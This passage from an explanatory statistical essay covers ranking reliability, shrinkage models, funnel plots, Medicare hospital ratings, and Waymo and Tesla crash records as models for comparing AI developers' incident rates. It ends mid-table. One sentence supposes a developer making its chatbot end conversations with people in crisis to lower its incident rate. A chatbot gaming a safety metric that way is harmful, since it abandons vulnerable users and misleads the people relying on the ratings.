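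Reliability depends on how much rates vary across developers as well as on the incident counts. If developers' log rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 and Poisson chance is the only source of noise, a developer needs about 9 incidents to reach a reliability of 0.7. The number needed rises to 26 if the standard deviation is 0.3, and to about 230 if it is 0.1.

A reliability of 0.7 does not make a ranking stable. A test could distinguish two developers with 9 incidents each only if their recorded rates differed about 2.5-fold. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (Glance, Nerenz and colleagues, 2021) compared hospitals' rankings on 28 Medicare measures in 2014–2017 and 2015–2018. Most measures had reliabilities above 0.7, yet on the typical measure, 70% of hospitals moved to a different tenth of the ranking, even though the two periods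 overlapped. When the ranking was divided into three groups instead of ten, 34% of hospitals changed group.

When hospitals were grouped as "better than average", "average" and "worse than average", only 3.8% changed group. The typical measure put about 96% of hospitals in the average group, though, so if equal numbers entered and left the other two groups, almost half of the hospitals labelled better or worse than average lost that label.

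### League tables

In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) examined rankings of schools and surgeons. They adjusted final exam results at English schools and colleges for pupils' earlier grades, using data on 21,654 pupils at 325 institutions. In a sample of 75 institutions, about two thirds of pairs had adjusted results too close to separate.

Adjusted death rates for 17 New York heart surgeons ranged from 1.0% to 5.5%. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter treated each surgeon separately, they found three whose rates clearly differed from the state average, but with a multilevel model they found only one. They also cite a finding that 46% of New York's surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other in a single year. Critics blamed this on poor risk adjustment, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter argue that such movement is inevitable among surgeons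 of broadly similar ability.

Rankings were no steadier in a group about as small as the set of main AI developers. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* followed nine units for six years and found that their ranks fluctuated substantially. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter likewise call ranks "extremely unreliable" and warn that they can unfairly penalise or credit small institutions.

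An analyst can use simulation to estimate an interval for each developer's rank. They draw a plausible rate for each developer from the fitted model, rank the developers by these rates, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of a developer's ranks form its interval.

For the four developers in the earlier shrinkage example, this method gives developer A, which had 2 incidents, a rank interval from first to fourth. A has just over a one in four chance of being the most dangerous and about a one in ten chance of being the safest. Developer B, which had 60 incidents, has an interval from first to second.

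Goldstein and Spiegelhalter found that multilevel models make estimated rates more accurate but ranks more uncertain. Shrinkage brings the estimated rates closer together, so small errors are enough to change their order. They conclude that a ranking can help identify a few extreme institutions for further study, but is not enough to judge any of them.

### Thresholds and funnel plots

The probability that a developer's rate exceeds some threshold is often more useful than its rank. For the same four developers, whose group has an average rate of 2, the gamma-Poisson model gives these probabilities:

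| Developer | Incidents | Raw rate | Above average | More than 50% above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4.0 | 62% | 24% |
| B | 60 | 3.0 | 99.7% | 39% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 15% | 2% |
| D | 30 | 1.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |

B's incident rate is almost certainly above average, but probably not by more than half. The model provides little information about A. A regulator that wanted to audit every developer with at least a 30% chance of exceeding the higher threshold would audit only B, although A has the higher raw rate.

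A funnel plot shows all the developers without ranking them. It plots each developer's observed-to-expected ratio on the vertical axis against its expected number of incidents on the horizontal axis. Control limits on either side of 1 mark the range of ratios that chance would normally produce. These limits narrow as the expected number grows, forming a funnel. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide on the statistical software archive CRAN, draws on methods that Spiegelhalter published in 2005.

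The 95% limits are roughly

1 ± 1.96 / √expected

In the earlier case-mix example, developer B had 290 incidents when 250 were expected. Its ratio of 1.16 is outside the limits for 250 expected incidents, which are 0.88 and 1.12. The other developer had 840 incidents when 880 were expected, and its ratio of 0.95 is within its limits of 0.93 and 1.07.

Overdispersion widens the funnel. If unmeasured differences give developers' log rates a standard deviation of 0.2, the limits become

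1 ± 1.96 × √(1/expected + 0.2²)

| Expected incidents | Limits from chance alone | Limits with unmeasured differences |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.61–1.39 | 0.45–1.55 |
| 250 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.59–1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.61–1.39 |

Developer B is now well inside the wider limits. For larger developers, these limits stop narrowing and become nearly parallel, as REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes. Without this correction, almost any very large developer would look abnormal.

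The correction can greatly change the results. In CRAN's example, which compares lengths of stay for Arizona patients at 54 hospitals, 25 hospitals were outside the ordinary limits, but only 9 were outside the widened ones. Much of the extra variation is unsurprising because the plot counts days in hospital, and one patient's ten-day stay adds ten days that are not independent of each other.

Wider limits can also hide real differences in safety if those differences are part of the extra variation. A funnel plot built around the average can show only that a developer is unusual, so if every developer became equally dangerous, all of them would be near 1.

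Checking many developers creates false alarms too. With ten equally safe developers, there is a 40% chance that at least one falls outside the 95% limits. Analysts therefore often add 99.8% limits, which replace 1.96 with 3.09 and reduce that chance to 2%. Someone choosing between two developers should still look at the ratio of their rates, because both can lie inside the funnel yet clearly differ.

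## What happened when hospitals were compared this way?

Medicare, the US public insurer, began publishing comparisons of hospital death rates in 1986. The most extreme result came from a hospice for the terminally ill, where 87.6% of patients died, although Medicare's model had predicted 22.5% (Iezzoni, *The Risks of Risk Adjustment*, 1997).

Better data on patients would have prevented that mistake, but the death rates of hospitals with few patients would still have been unstable. McNeil, Pedersen and Gatsonis (1992) recommended multilevel models, which medical researchers usually call hierarchical models. In *Statistical Methods for Profiling Providers of Medical Care*, Normand, Glickman and Gatsonis (1997) used such a model to calculate the probability that a hospital's death rate exceeds a given level. *Improving the statistical approach to health care provider profiling* (1997) gave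 the example of the probability that a hospital's true death rate for heart surgery was above 3.33%.

Multilevel models can greatly narrow the apparent differences between hospitals. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* covers 43,247 heart-attack patients at 68 Swedish hospitals. The hospitals' crude death rates ranged from 3.45% to 17.32%, but the multilevel estimates, even without adjustment for how ill the patients were, ranged only from 6.27% to 12.21%.

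### The predicted-to-expected ratio

Medicare later used a multilevel model for Hospital Compare, a website where patients could look up their local hospitals. The model gives each patient a probability of death p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = hospital effect + effects of the patient's risk factors

The left side is the log odds of death, which replaces the log rate because each patient either dies or survives. The hospital effects follow a normal distribution, like the developer effects in a model of incidents. Medicare then calculates a hospital's result in four steps:

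1. Calculate each patient's risk of death using the hospital's own effect, after shrinkage. The sum of these risks is the number of predicted deaths.
2. Calculate the same patients' risks again using the average hospital effect. This sum is the number of expected deaths.
3. Divide predicted deaths by expected deaths.
4. Multiply the ratio by the national death rate, so that the public sees a percentage.

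Suppose a hospital treats 20 heart-attack patients, each with a 15% risk of death at an average hospital, and six of them die. It has three expected deaths, so its observed-to-expected ratio is 2. If hospital effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, the model shrinks this hospital's effect to about 0.11. Each patient's risk is then 16.4%, which gives 3.3 predicted deaths and a predicted-to-expected ratio of 1.10. A hospital with 1,000 such patients and 300 deaths would also have an observed-to-expected ratio of 2, but its predicted-to-expected ratio would be 1.87.

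"Predicted" is a confusing name, because the number is a shrunken version of deaths that have already happened. The ratio also does not show which of two hospitals is better for a particular patient. The white paper *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of one hospital with an expected death rate of 6% and another, with much sicker patients, at 16%. If both perform as expected, both have a ratio of 1. Ash and colleagues were a committee of statisticians that Medicare had asked to review its method. They considered "Hospital Compare" an unfortunate name for the website, because its ratios were not meant for comparing hospitals with each other.

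Medicare still adjusts its measures to balance precision against timeliness. For payments in fiscal year 2027, its measure of deaths after strokes will use two years of data instead of three but add patients from Medicare's privately run plans, according to the Quality Reporting Center (2026).

### Should small hospitals shrink towards other small hospitals?

Medicare's model pulls every hospital's estimated death rate towards the same average, and pulls the estimates for small hospitals most. If small hospitals have higher death rates, the model will systematically underestimate them. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that the model significantly underestimated deaths at small ones. Adding each hospital's volume of heart-attack patients to the model significantly improved its predictions.

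The underestimate is hard to see at any single small hospital, because a handful of patients cannot contradict the model. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* therefore tested the model on small hospitals as a group. The researchers fitted several models to two years of Medicare heart-attack records and used them to predict deaths in the next six months. They took the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart-attack patients, at most 23 in three years, and matched each of their 1,302 patients with five similar patients at the busiest fifth:

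| Deaths within 30 days | Smallest hospitals | Similar patients at the busiest hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Model with a volume term | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The actual gap was 8.5 percentage points, and Medicare's model predicted 1.5. In the model with a volume term, each doubling of a hospital's volume reduced the odds of death by about 7%. A more elaborate model included nurses per bed, trainee doctors per bed and whether the hospital could perform heart procedures. It predicted deaths better overall, but its predicted death rate for the smallest hospitals, 29.6%, was slightly less accurate than the simpler volume model's.

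These results show that volume improves the predictions, not that low volume causes deaths. Whether it belongs in a public rating also depends on where it enters the calculation. Suppose that patients with a 15% risk at an average hospital have a 22% risk at a typical small one. The table gives the results for two small hospitals with 20 such patients each:

| | Six deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
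| Observed-to-expected ratio | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Shrunk towards the average hospital | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Shrunk towards small hospitals | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Shrunk towards small hospitals, and compared with them | 1.04 | 0.91 |

In the third row, volume affects only the predicted deaths, so the standard of comparison is still the average hospital. In the last row, volume affects the expected deaths too, so small hospitals are compared only with one another, which hides their poor results. Ash and colleagues firmly reject this last option because Medicare's task is to compare every hospital with the national standard. Some defenders of Medicare's model thought even separate shrinkage targets conflicted with that task.

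Another objection is that shrinkage is harsh on small hospitals that really are good. The hospital with one death had a third of the expected deaths, but shrinking its ratio towards those of other small hospitals raises it to 1.33, which is worse than average. This may still be the best estimate for a patient, because a few deaths more or less are weak evidence. Ash and colleagues suggest using other hospital characteristics to identify the good small hospitals.

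They also point out that low volume can result from poor quality, if patients avoid bad hospitals. Low volume may also indicate that the model has not fully accounted for how ill small hospitals' patients are. The matched patients in the later study looked alike on the recorded risk factors, but they may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The committee neither endorsed nor rejected volume as a shrinkage target. It gave priority to characteristics such as the number of beds, and thought that using volume from earlier years would probably be unproblematic.

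Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, tested volume-based targets on 115,084 operations to replace heart valves at 1,166 hospitals. They first compared the deaths in each size group with Medicare's usual ratio:

| Operations per hospital | Observed-to-expected ratio for the group | Median predicted-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
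| 25–49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 50–124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

With volume-based targets, the median ratios no longer differed significantly from the observed ones. The researchers also converted both methods' results into ratings of one to five stars. The two ratings disagreed for 29% of the smallest hospitals, but only about 8% to 11% of hospitals in the other groups. The researchers concluded that Medicare's method does not distort star ratings for hospitals above its reporting threshold of 25 cases.

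That reassurance applies to the star ratings, which are coarse. Hospitals with 25 to 49 operations had 37% more deaths than expected, which a patient could not have known from the typical ratio of 0.98. There is therefore a strong case for including volume in the model when the results are meant to help people choose a hospital, but the records of other small hospitals are a poor basis for a regulator to decide whether to punish one.

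### Are busy hospitals safer because they are busy?

When different hospitals are compared, busy ones usually have better results. *Hospital Volume and Surgical Mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer et al., 2002) covers 2.5 million Medicare operations of 14 types. Death rates fell as volume rose for all 14, but by very different amounts. For removal of part of the pancreas, the adjusted death rate was 16.3% at the lowest-volume hospitals and 3.8% at the highest-volume ones. For surgery on the neck arteries, it was 1.7% and 1.5%.

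A later study, *Hospital volume and operative mortality in the modern era*, covered 3,282,127 Medicare patients who had one of eight operations between 2000 and 2009. Busier hospitals had lower death rates for all eight, and the relationship strengthened over the decade for five. For removal of the oesophagus, the odds of death at very low-volume hospitals were 2.25 times those at very high-volume ones in 2000–2001 and 3.68 times in 2008–2009, according to CTSNet.

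The benefit of higher volume can level off. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) studied 734,972 Medicare hospital stays for heart attacks, 1.3 million for heart failure and 1.4 million for pneumonia. Hospitals that treated more patients had lower death rates for all three conditions, but only up to a threshold of about 610 patients a year for heart attacks, 500 for heart failure and 210 for pneumonia. A single volume coefficient cannot represent this pattern because it gives every doubling of volume the same effect.

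For some conditions the evidence is less consistent. *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients* pooled 17 studies and estimated that high-volume hospitals had 10% lower odds of death. But when the studies' raw numbers are added together, the death rate is higher at high-volume hospitals (25.6%) than at low-volume ones (22.4%), probably because studies with high death rates contributed more of the high-volume patients. Results also varied greatly between studies. *Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure*, based on 261,412 patients in 2008, argues against rating hospitals' surgery by volume at all.

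None of these comparisons shows what happens when a hospital grows. Researchers have two main explanations for the association between volume and results. "Practice makes perfect" means that doing more operations improves a hospital's results, and "selective referral" means that good results attract patients. *Does practice make perfect* recounts that Luft and colleagues suggested selective referral in 1979. A year later, Luft tried to separate the two statistically and found that selective referral had the stronger effect. Luft, Hunt and Maerki (1987), in *The Volume-Outcome Relationship*, found evidence for both, though their relative strength varied by medical condition.

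The best evidence comes from hospitals whose patient volume changed for reasons unrelated to their results. *Estimating Returns to Hospital Volume* (Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström, 2019) used the opening and closing of cancer clinics in Sweden, which suddenly changed how many patients the other hospitals treated. In more than 100,000 episodes of cancer surgery, survival improved substantially when volume rose. Practice therefore seems to matter for difficult surgery, but this may be a poor guide to whether a software company gets safer as it grows.

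### Fixed effects or random effects?

Medicare's model uses random hospital effects. In *On Monitoring Outcomes of Medical Providers*, Kalbfleisch and Wolfe (2013) argue instead for fixed effects, which involve no shrinkage. Medicare was already using fixed effects to compare dialysis centres when Ash and colleagues wrote their white paper.

The white paper summarises an earlier, unpublished version of the argument. Random-effects estimates have smaller errors on average, but larger errors for exceptional providers, the ones a regulator most wants to find. Fixed effects also have more statistical power to detect these providers.

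An example shows where that power comes from. Suppose true provider effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, and chance adds error with the same standard deviation, as it would for a provider with 25 incidents. A provider with a true effect of 0.4 has a rate 49% above typical. A fixed-effects test at the usual 95% level would flag it 52% of the time. A random-effects model would halve the provider's estimated effect, and the resulting 95% interval would lie above zero only 22% of the time.

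However, the fixed-effects test would also wrongly flag 2.5% of exactly average providers as dangerous, compared with 0.3% under random effects. Both methods rank providers with equally precise estimates in the same order, so they would flag the same ones if an analyst set the thresholds to give equal false alarm rates. For these providers, fixed effects has more power only because its threshold for flagging is lower. A lower threshold may suit a regulator that follows a flag with a cheap inspection, but not one that follows it with a fine.

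The stronger argument for fixed effects is that they adjust better for case mix when sicker patients tend to go to worse hospitals. A random-effects model then attributes some of the harm from bad care to illness, which makes the worst hospitals look better than they are. A fixed-effects model avoids this by estimating the effect of illness only from comparisons of patients within the same hospital.

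Fixed effects work badly when providers have little data. For example, a developer with no incidents would have an estimated log rate of minus infinity. As a compromise, Ash and colleagues recommend keeping random effects but adding hospital characteristics as predictors, so that the random effects account for less of the difference between hospitals. Mundlak's method is a version of this that directly addresses the problem of sick patients at bad hospitals.

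### What publication did in New York

New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery around 1990, first by hospital and then by surgeon. Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41% in three years:

| | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 3.52% | 2.78% |
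| Expected death rate, given patients' recorded risks | 2.62% | 3.54% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% |

The actual death rate fell by only 21%. On the log scale, more than half of the adjusted improvement came from the rise in expected deaths. Surgeons may have operated on sicker patients, or hospitals may have recorded more of their patients' illnesses once doing so improved their ratings.

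Bypass surgery was also getting safer elsewhere. Ghali and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery*, found a similar decline in Massachusetts, which did not publish such ratings. But Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths among Medicare bypass patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Publishing the ratings may have contributed to the difference, but so may the private feedback New York gave its hospitals at the same time.

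The main worry was that surgeons would protect their ratings by turning away very sick patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared Medicare patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published ratings, with those in other states. The study measured illness by each patient's hospital spending in the year before, which surgeons could not change by recording more diagnoses. After the two states began publishing ratings, their bypass patients were healthier than before, relative to bypass patients elsewhere.

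Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. This matters because turning sick patients away from surgery improves surgical results even if those patients die. The researchers found higher costs and worse health, especially among sicker patients, and concluded that the ratings did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Peterson and colleagues had found no sign that New Yorkers were losing access to surgery. The share who left the state for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and older heart-attack patients became more likely to have a bypass. But this does not rule out avoidance, since the extra operations could have gone to healthier patients. Dranove's evidence on avoidance is more convincing, because it rests on a measure of illness independent of surgeons' records. It is weaker on the total effect of publication,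 because many bypass patients have not had a heart attack, and because the data end in 1994, before any slower improvements could appear.

### What carries over to AI developers

The predicted-to-expected ratio works for AI incidents with little change. With few developers, however, the choice of average matters much more than it does for hospitals. Suppose eight small developers have 5 units of exposure each and a rate of 4, while two large ones have 100 units each and a rate of 2. The average developer's rate is 3.6, but the average over all use is 2.3. A developer with a rate of 3 would therefore look safer than average by the first measure but more dangerous by the second. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* similarly criticises Medicare's ratio for using the typical hospital as its baseline, although most patients go to larger and safer ones.

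The dispute over volume would be hard to settle for AI. With 4,289 hospitals, the 95% interval for the volume coefficient ran from −0.116 to −0.096. If ten developers varied as much in size as the hospitals did and each supplied as much information, the interval would be about 20 times as wide, from roughly −0.31 to +0.10. Because that interval includes zero, it would not establish whether large developers were safer.

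Checking the model on small developers as a group would not help much either. Of the 1,302 patients at the smallest hospitals, about 369 died and Medicare's model predicted about 301, a difference of more than four standard deviations. If five small AI developers had 20 incidents in total and the model was wrong by the same proportion, it would have predicted about 16, and chance could easily explain that difference.

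Medicare also has records of which patients were admitted and which died within 30 days, even if the hospital didn't report the death. Its data on patients' illnesses are less reliable because they come from bills. AI incident databases have neither a full list of users nor an independent record of what happened to them. For chatbots, the closest equivalent would be to follow a random sample of users, with their consent, for a fixed period and check hospital or death records for harm.

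If the results were public, it would be especially important to follow everyone who sought help. A developer worried about its rating could make its chatbot end conversations with people in crisis, much as a surgeon might decline a risky patient. The incident rate would fall whether those people found better help elsewhere or none at all, and researchers could tell which had happened only by keeping track of them.

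## What do self-driving records show when developers are compared?

Self-driving cars provide the best public data for comparing AI developers, because companies have to report their crashes and miles are a natural measure of exposure. Even here, most of the denominators are missing. No national rule makes American companies report how far their cars drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers.)

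### What companies have to report

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a driverless car's crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It has until the middle of the next month to report a milder crash that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. If the damage is below $1,000, it has to report the crash only if its own car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. Late, incomplete or false reports can lead to fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

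The $1,000 threshold took effect on 16 June 2025. Before that, companies had to report crashes that caused any damage, and California has applied a similar standard to companies testing there since 2014. If another driver bumped a stationary robotaxi and caused $500 of damage, the crash counted in May 2025 but not in July. The number of reported crashes can therefore fall after the change even if driving doesn't improve. A period effect would not fully correct this if minor bumps make up a larger share of one company's reports than another's.

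The reports also need a lot of cleaning. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS summary, started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had both reported the same crashes. The researchers then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash, such as a parking gate touching a car. For the remaining 736, they read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159:

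| Company | Reported crashes | Police-reportable | Police-reportable and driverless | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 64 | About 50 million |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 41 | Not available |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | – | Not available |
| Others | 54 | 10 | – | Not available |

Waymo has the most crashes in every column of the table, but the table doesn't show whether it also had the highest crash rate. Police-reportable crashes made up 35% of Cruise's crashes and 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's crashes may have been more severe, or it may have reported fewer of its minor crashes.

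Without Cruise's mileage, an analyst can still calculate how many miles Cruise would have needed to match Waymo's crash rate. Of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes, 32 were in San Francisco, and nearly all 41 happened in 2023, the year it stopped driverless operation. Waymo had six driverless crashes in San Francisco that year in about 2.5 million miles, or 2.44 per million. At that rate, Cruise would have needed 32 / 2.44 = 13 million miles there, five times as many as Waymo drove. But six crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's rate precisely. The 95% interval for its crash count extends to 13, and at that higher rate Cruise would have needed 6 million miles.

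Mileage data still have gaps. Avride, another robotaxi company, filed eight monthly crash reports for June 2026, according to EVwire (2026), but without knowing how many miles its cars drove, we can't tell whether its crash rate was high or low.

### Waymo and Tesla

The available figures allow a rough comparison between Waymo and Tesla. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Fortune (2026) put the early record at 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 crashes without monitors in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026.

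Tesla's and Waymo's records don't cover the same period. The closest Waymo equivalent to Tesla's 24 crashes of all severities is the 372 crashes with no operator in the IIHS sample. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among Tesla's 24. Waymo's published injury-crash rate through June 2026 implies about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles.

The shrunken rates use the gamma-Poisson formula, (s + crashes) / (r + miles), with miles in millions. Two companies are too few to estimate s and r, so an analyst has to choose them. For all reported crashes, the table uses s = 2 and r = 0.2, a prior average of 10 crashes per million miles. For injury crashes, it uses s = 2 and r = 2, a prior average of 1 per million miles, with 95% of the prior probability between 0.12 and 2.8.

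| Record | Crashes | Million miles | Source of miles | Raw rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All reported crashes** | | | | | |
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–2024 | 372 | 50 | Waymo | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Tesla, with monitors, to January 2026 | 14 | 0.8 | Estimate in Fortune | 17.5 | 16.0 |
| Tesla, driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 | Motorhead | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| **Injury crashes** | | | | | |
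| Waymo, driverless, to June 2026 | 182 | 271.3 | Waymo | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Tesla, driverless, to September 2026 | 1 | 2 | Motorhead | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For Tesla's driverless cars, the arithmetic is (2 + 24) / (0.2 + 2) = 11.8 for all crashes and (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.75 for injury crashes.

For all reported crashes, Tesla's driverless rate is about 60% higher than Waymo's, a gap of 2.3 standard errors. The reporting rules favour Tesla, because its crashes all came under the newer $1,000 threshold and Waymo's came under the older, stricter rule. But the rates would be equal if Tesla's cars had really driven 3.2 million miles instead of 2 million. The cities also differ, and the table compares Tesla's new service with four years of Waymo's older one.

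The injury figures cannot show which company has the higher injury rate, and Tesla's estimate depends mostly on the prior. Under the chosen prior, the probability that Tesla's true injury rate is higher than Waymo's is about 50%. If the prior's mean were instead the human average of 3.77 per million (s = 2, r = 0.53), Tesla's estimate would rise to 1.2 and the probability to about 75%, while Waymo's estimate would hardly change.

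Tesla's mileage is the weakest part of the comparison. In July 2026 Tesla said that customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, according to The Standard, of which 380,000 were without a monitor. By early September it had added 620,000 more, Electrek reports. Motorhead's figure of nearly 2 million by the end of September would then require about as many miles in one month as in the previous seven, unless it includes driving without passengers. (Waymo's total does include such driving.)

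The 2.5 million total is a poor denominator because it presumably includes the San Francisco Bay Area, where a human driver supervises Tesla's software. *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) lists the area among the service's live markets. The federal order does not require companies to report minor crashes in supervised cars, so a crash rate based on this total would include the Bay Area miles but omit many of the crashes there.

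Such gaps can reverse a trend. Motorhead argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than its mileage, with 15 driverless crashes in August and September after 9 in the previous three months. But by the mileage figures above, the 9 crashes up to July came in roughly 0.4 million miles and the later 15 in about 1.6 million, so the rate would have fallen from about 24 per million miles to 9. Some of that fall may be an artefact, if the July figure counts only paid miles and the September figure counts all miles.

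Tesla has also claimed that its first 380,000 unsupervised miles passed without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. A fleet with the human injury crash rate of 3.77 per million miles would have a 24% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, so an average human record could easily look as clean.

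Fortune compared the first 14 crashes with two human benchmarks and found that Tesla's cars crashed four times as often by one and eight times as often by the other. The second benchmark, one crash per 500,000 miles, is close to the national rate of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles. But a fleet's crash count is the number of its own vehicles in crashes, and the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the comparable human rate, as Waymo points out, is 3.3 vehicles per million miles. Using that rate lowers the second ratio from eight to about five, before any allowance for minor human crashes that are never reported to the police.

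The reports do not always show who was driving. Electrek (2026) describes a Tesla that hit a pole or tree in Houston at 2 mph while an employee was driving it remotely, according to the written narrative. Motorhead found five such crashes, three of them since January 2026, and in all five Tesla had reported its automated system as engaged. An analyst measuring the software's performance might exclude these crashes, but they belong in a measure of passenger risk because the remote driver is part of the service.

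### Waymo and human drivers

Most published results compare Waymo with people instead of with other developers:

| Waymo's driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million (to June 2024) | 73% | 84% | – |
| 127 million | – | – | 90% |
| 170 million (to December 2025) | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 82% | 82% | 94% |
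| 271 million (to June 2026) | 82% | 82% | 95% |

All the rows are Waymo's own analyses. The first was reported in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the second in Fortune (2026), the third in a Waymo update, the fourth in Waymo (2026), and the last on Waymo's safety data hub. Each row includes the miles in the rows above it, so the rows are not independent.

Waymo starts with human crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then divides each city into small areas and calculates

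expected crashes = sum over areas of (Waymo's miles × human crash rate)

This is the observed-to-expected method that hospitals use, with human drivers as the standard. Through June 2026, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over Waymo's miles. Waymo had about 182, a ratio of 0.18. The matching does not account for time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that means Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

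NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo also adjusts for this by dividing the police-reported human rate by 0.68. Without this step, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82% with no such adjustment, so under-reporting cannot explain most of the gap.

The benchmark for San Francisco matters more. Dividing the human injury rates in the IIHS study by 0.68 also gives 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, almost the same as Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco it gives 1.9, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Geography probably explains much of this gap. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most, and dense streets have more crashes. Waymo's method is better in principle, but the choice strongly affects the overall result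 because San Francisco supplies 30% of Waymo's miles and 54% of the expected injury crashes. With the lower benchmark, the overall reduction would be 71%.

### Outside checks and criticism

In the IIHS study, the main outside check, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.25 to 0.40.

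The result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Counting all 372 driverless reports would put Waymo's crash rate 83% above the human rate, because the human rate leaves out scrapes that people don't report to the police. Counting only the 25 crashes that the researchers were sure about would put it 88% below. They included the uncertain cases to be cautious, and the true rate is probably nearer to their figure than to either extreme. However, they took the mileage from Waymo, so their study is not an independent check on it.

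Insurance claims data don't depend on which crashes are reported to the police. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles. Compared with only human drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles account for little of the difference. However, Waymo took part in this study too.

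Part of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymo cars being empty when they crash. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in police-reportable crashes, 31 had nobody inside, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which do not depend on who is in its car, fell by just as much.

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune, says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Robotaxis drive extra miles between passengers, and a rate per mile doesn't show how much those miles add to the risk of each trip. But if Waymo's injury rate per mile is 18% of the human rate, a robotaxi trip would have to involve more than five times as much driving as a human-driven one to cancel out the advantage. Zipper's objection is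 stronger for deaths, since Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare them. Quartz (2026) also reports criticisms that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo.

These percentages can't be used to rank developers. A second company with 75% fewer crashes than human drivers in its own cities could still be safer than Waymo on the streets they share. Even for Waymo alone, the reduction in injury crashes varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

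### Did Waymo's rate change as it grew?

The yearly figures in the IIHS study allow a small test within cities. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from about 6.5 million in 2023 to 20.9 million in 2024, and in San Francisco from 2.5 million to 13.5 million:

| | Waymo 2023 | Waymo 2024 | Human drivers 2023 | Human drivers 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
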